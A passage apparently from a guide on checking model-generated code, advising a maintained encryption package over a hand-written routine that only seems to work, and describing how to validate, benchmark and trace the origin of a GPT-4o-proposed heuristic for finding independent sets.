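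A programmer should reject this routine even though it passes its tests. Changing the nonce would repair one fault, but someone without training in cryptography cannot reliably judge whether others remain. It is better to use a complete encryption scheme from a maintained package, such as Fernet in Python's `cryptography` package, which picks a fresh random value for each message and detects alterations. After checking that the package is the right one, the programmer adds it to the dependency list so that security tools can report faults discovered later. The model then needs to generate only a few lines, which a reviewer can compare with the package's documentation.

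### A new search heuristic

GPT-4o's age rule for finding large independent sets is a third kind of case. No reference implementation exists, and nobody has found an earlier source. But a few lines of separate code can confirm that no two nodes in the answer are connected, regardless of how the rule chose them.

The main remaining risk is that the program finds worse solutions or takes longer on the user's own networks than on the random ones in the study. A company could run the old and new versions side by side for a while and keep the better answer each time. To find out whether the age term is responsible for any gain, it would need to run an ablation. Neither test requires knowing the rule's origin, but the company should run a text search on any long passages the model added and respect the license of the original program.

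A researcher who wants to publish the rule as new has more to do, because they are claiming that it has no earlier source. They should search for the same idea under other names, such as the frequency penalties in tabu search, and report where they looked. They should also publish the prompts and the exact code, so that a reader who recognizes the rule can compare it with the earlier version.
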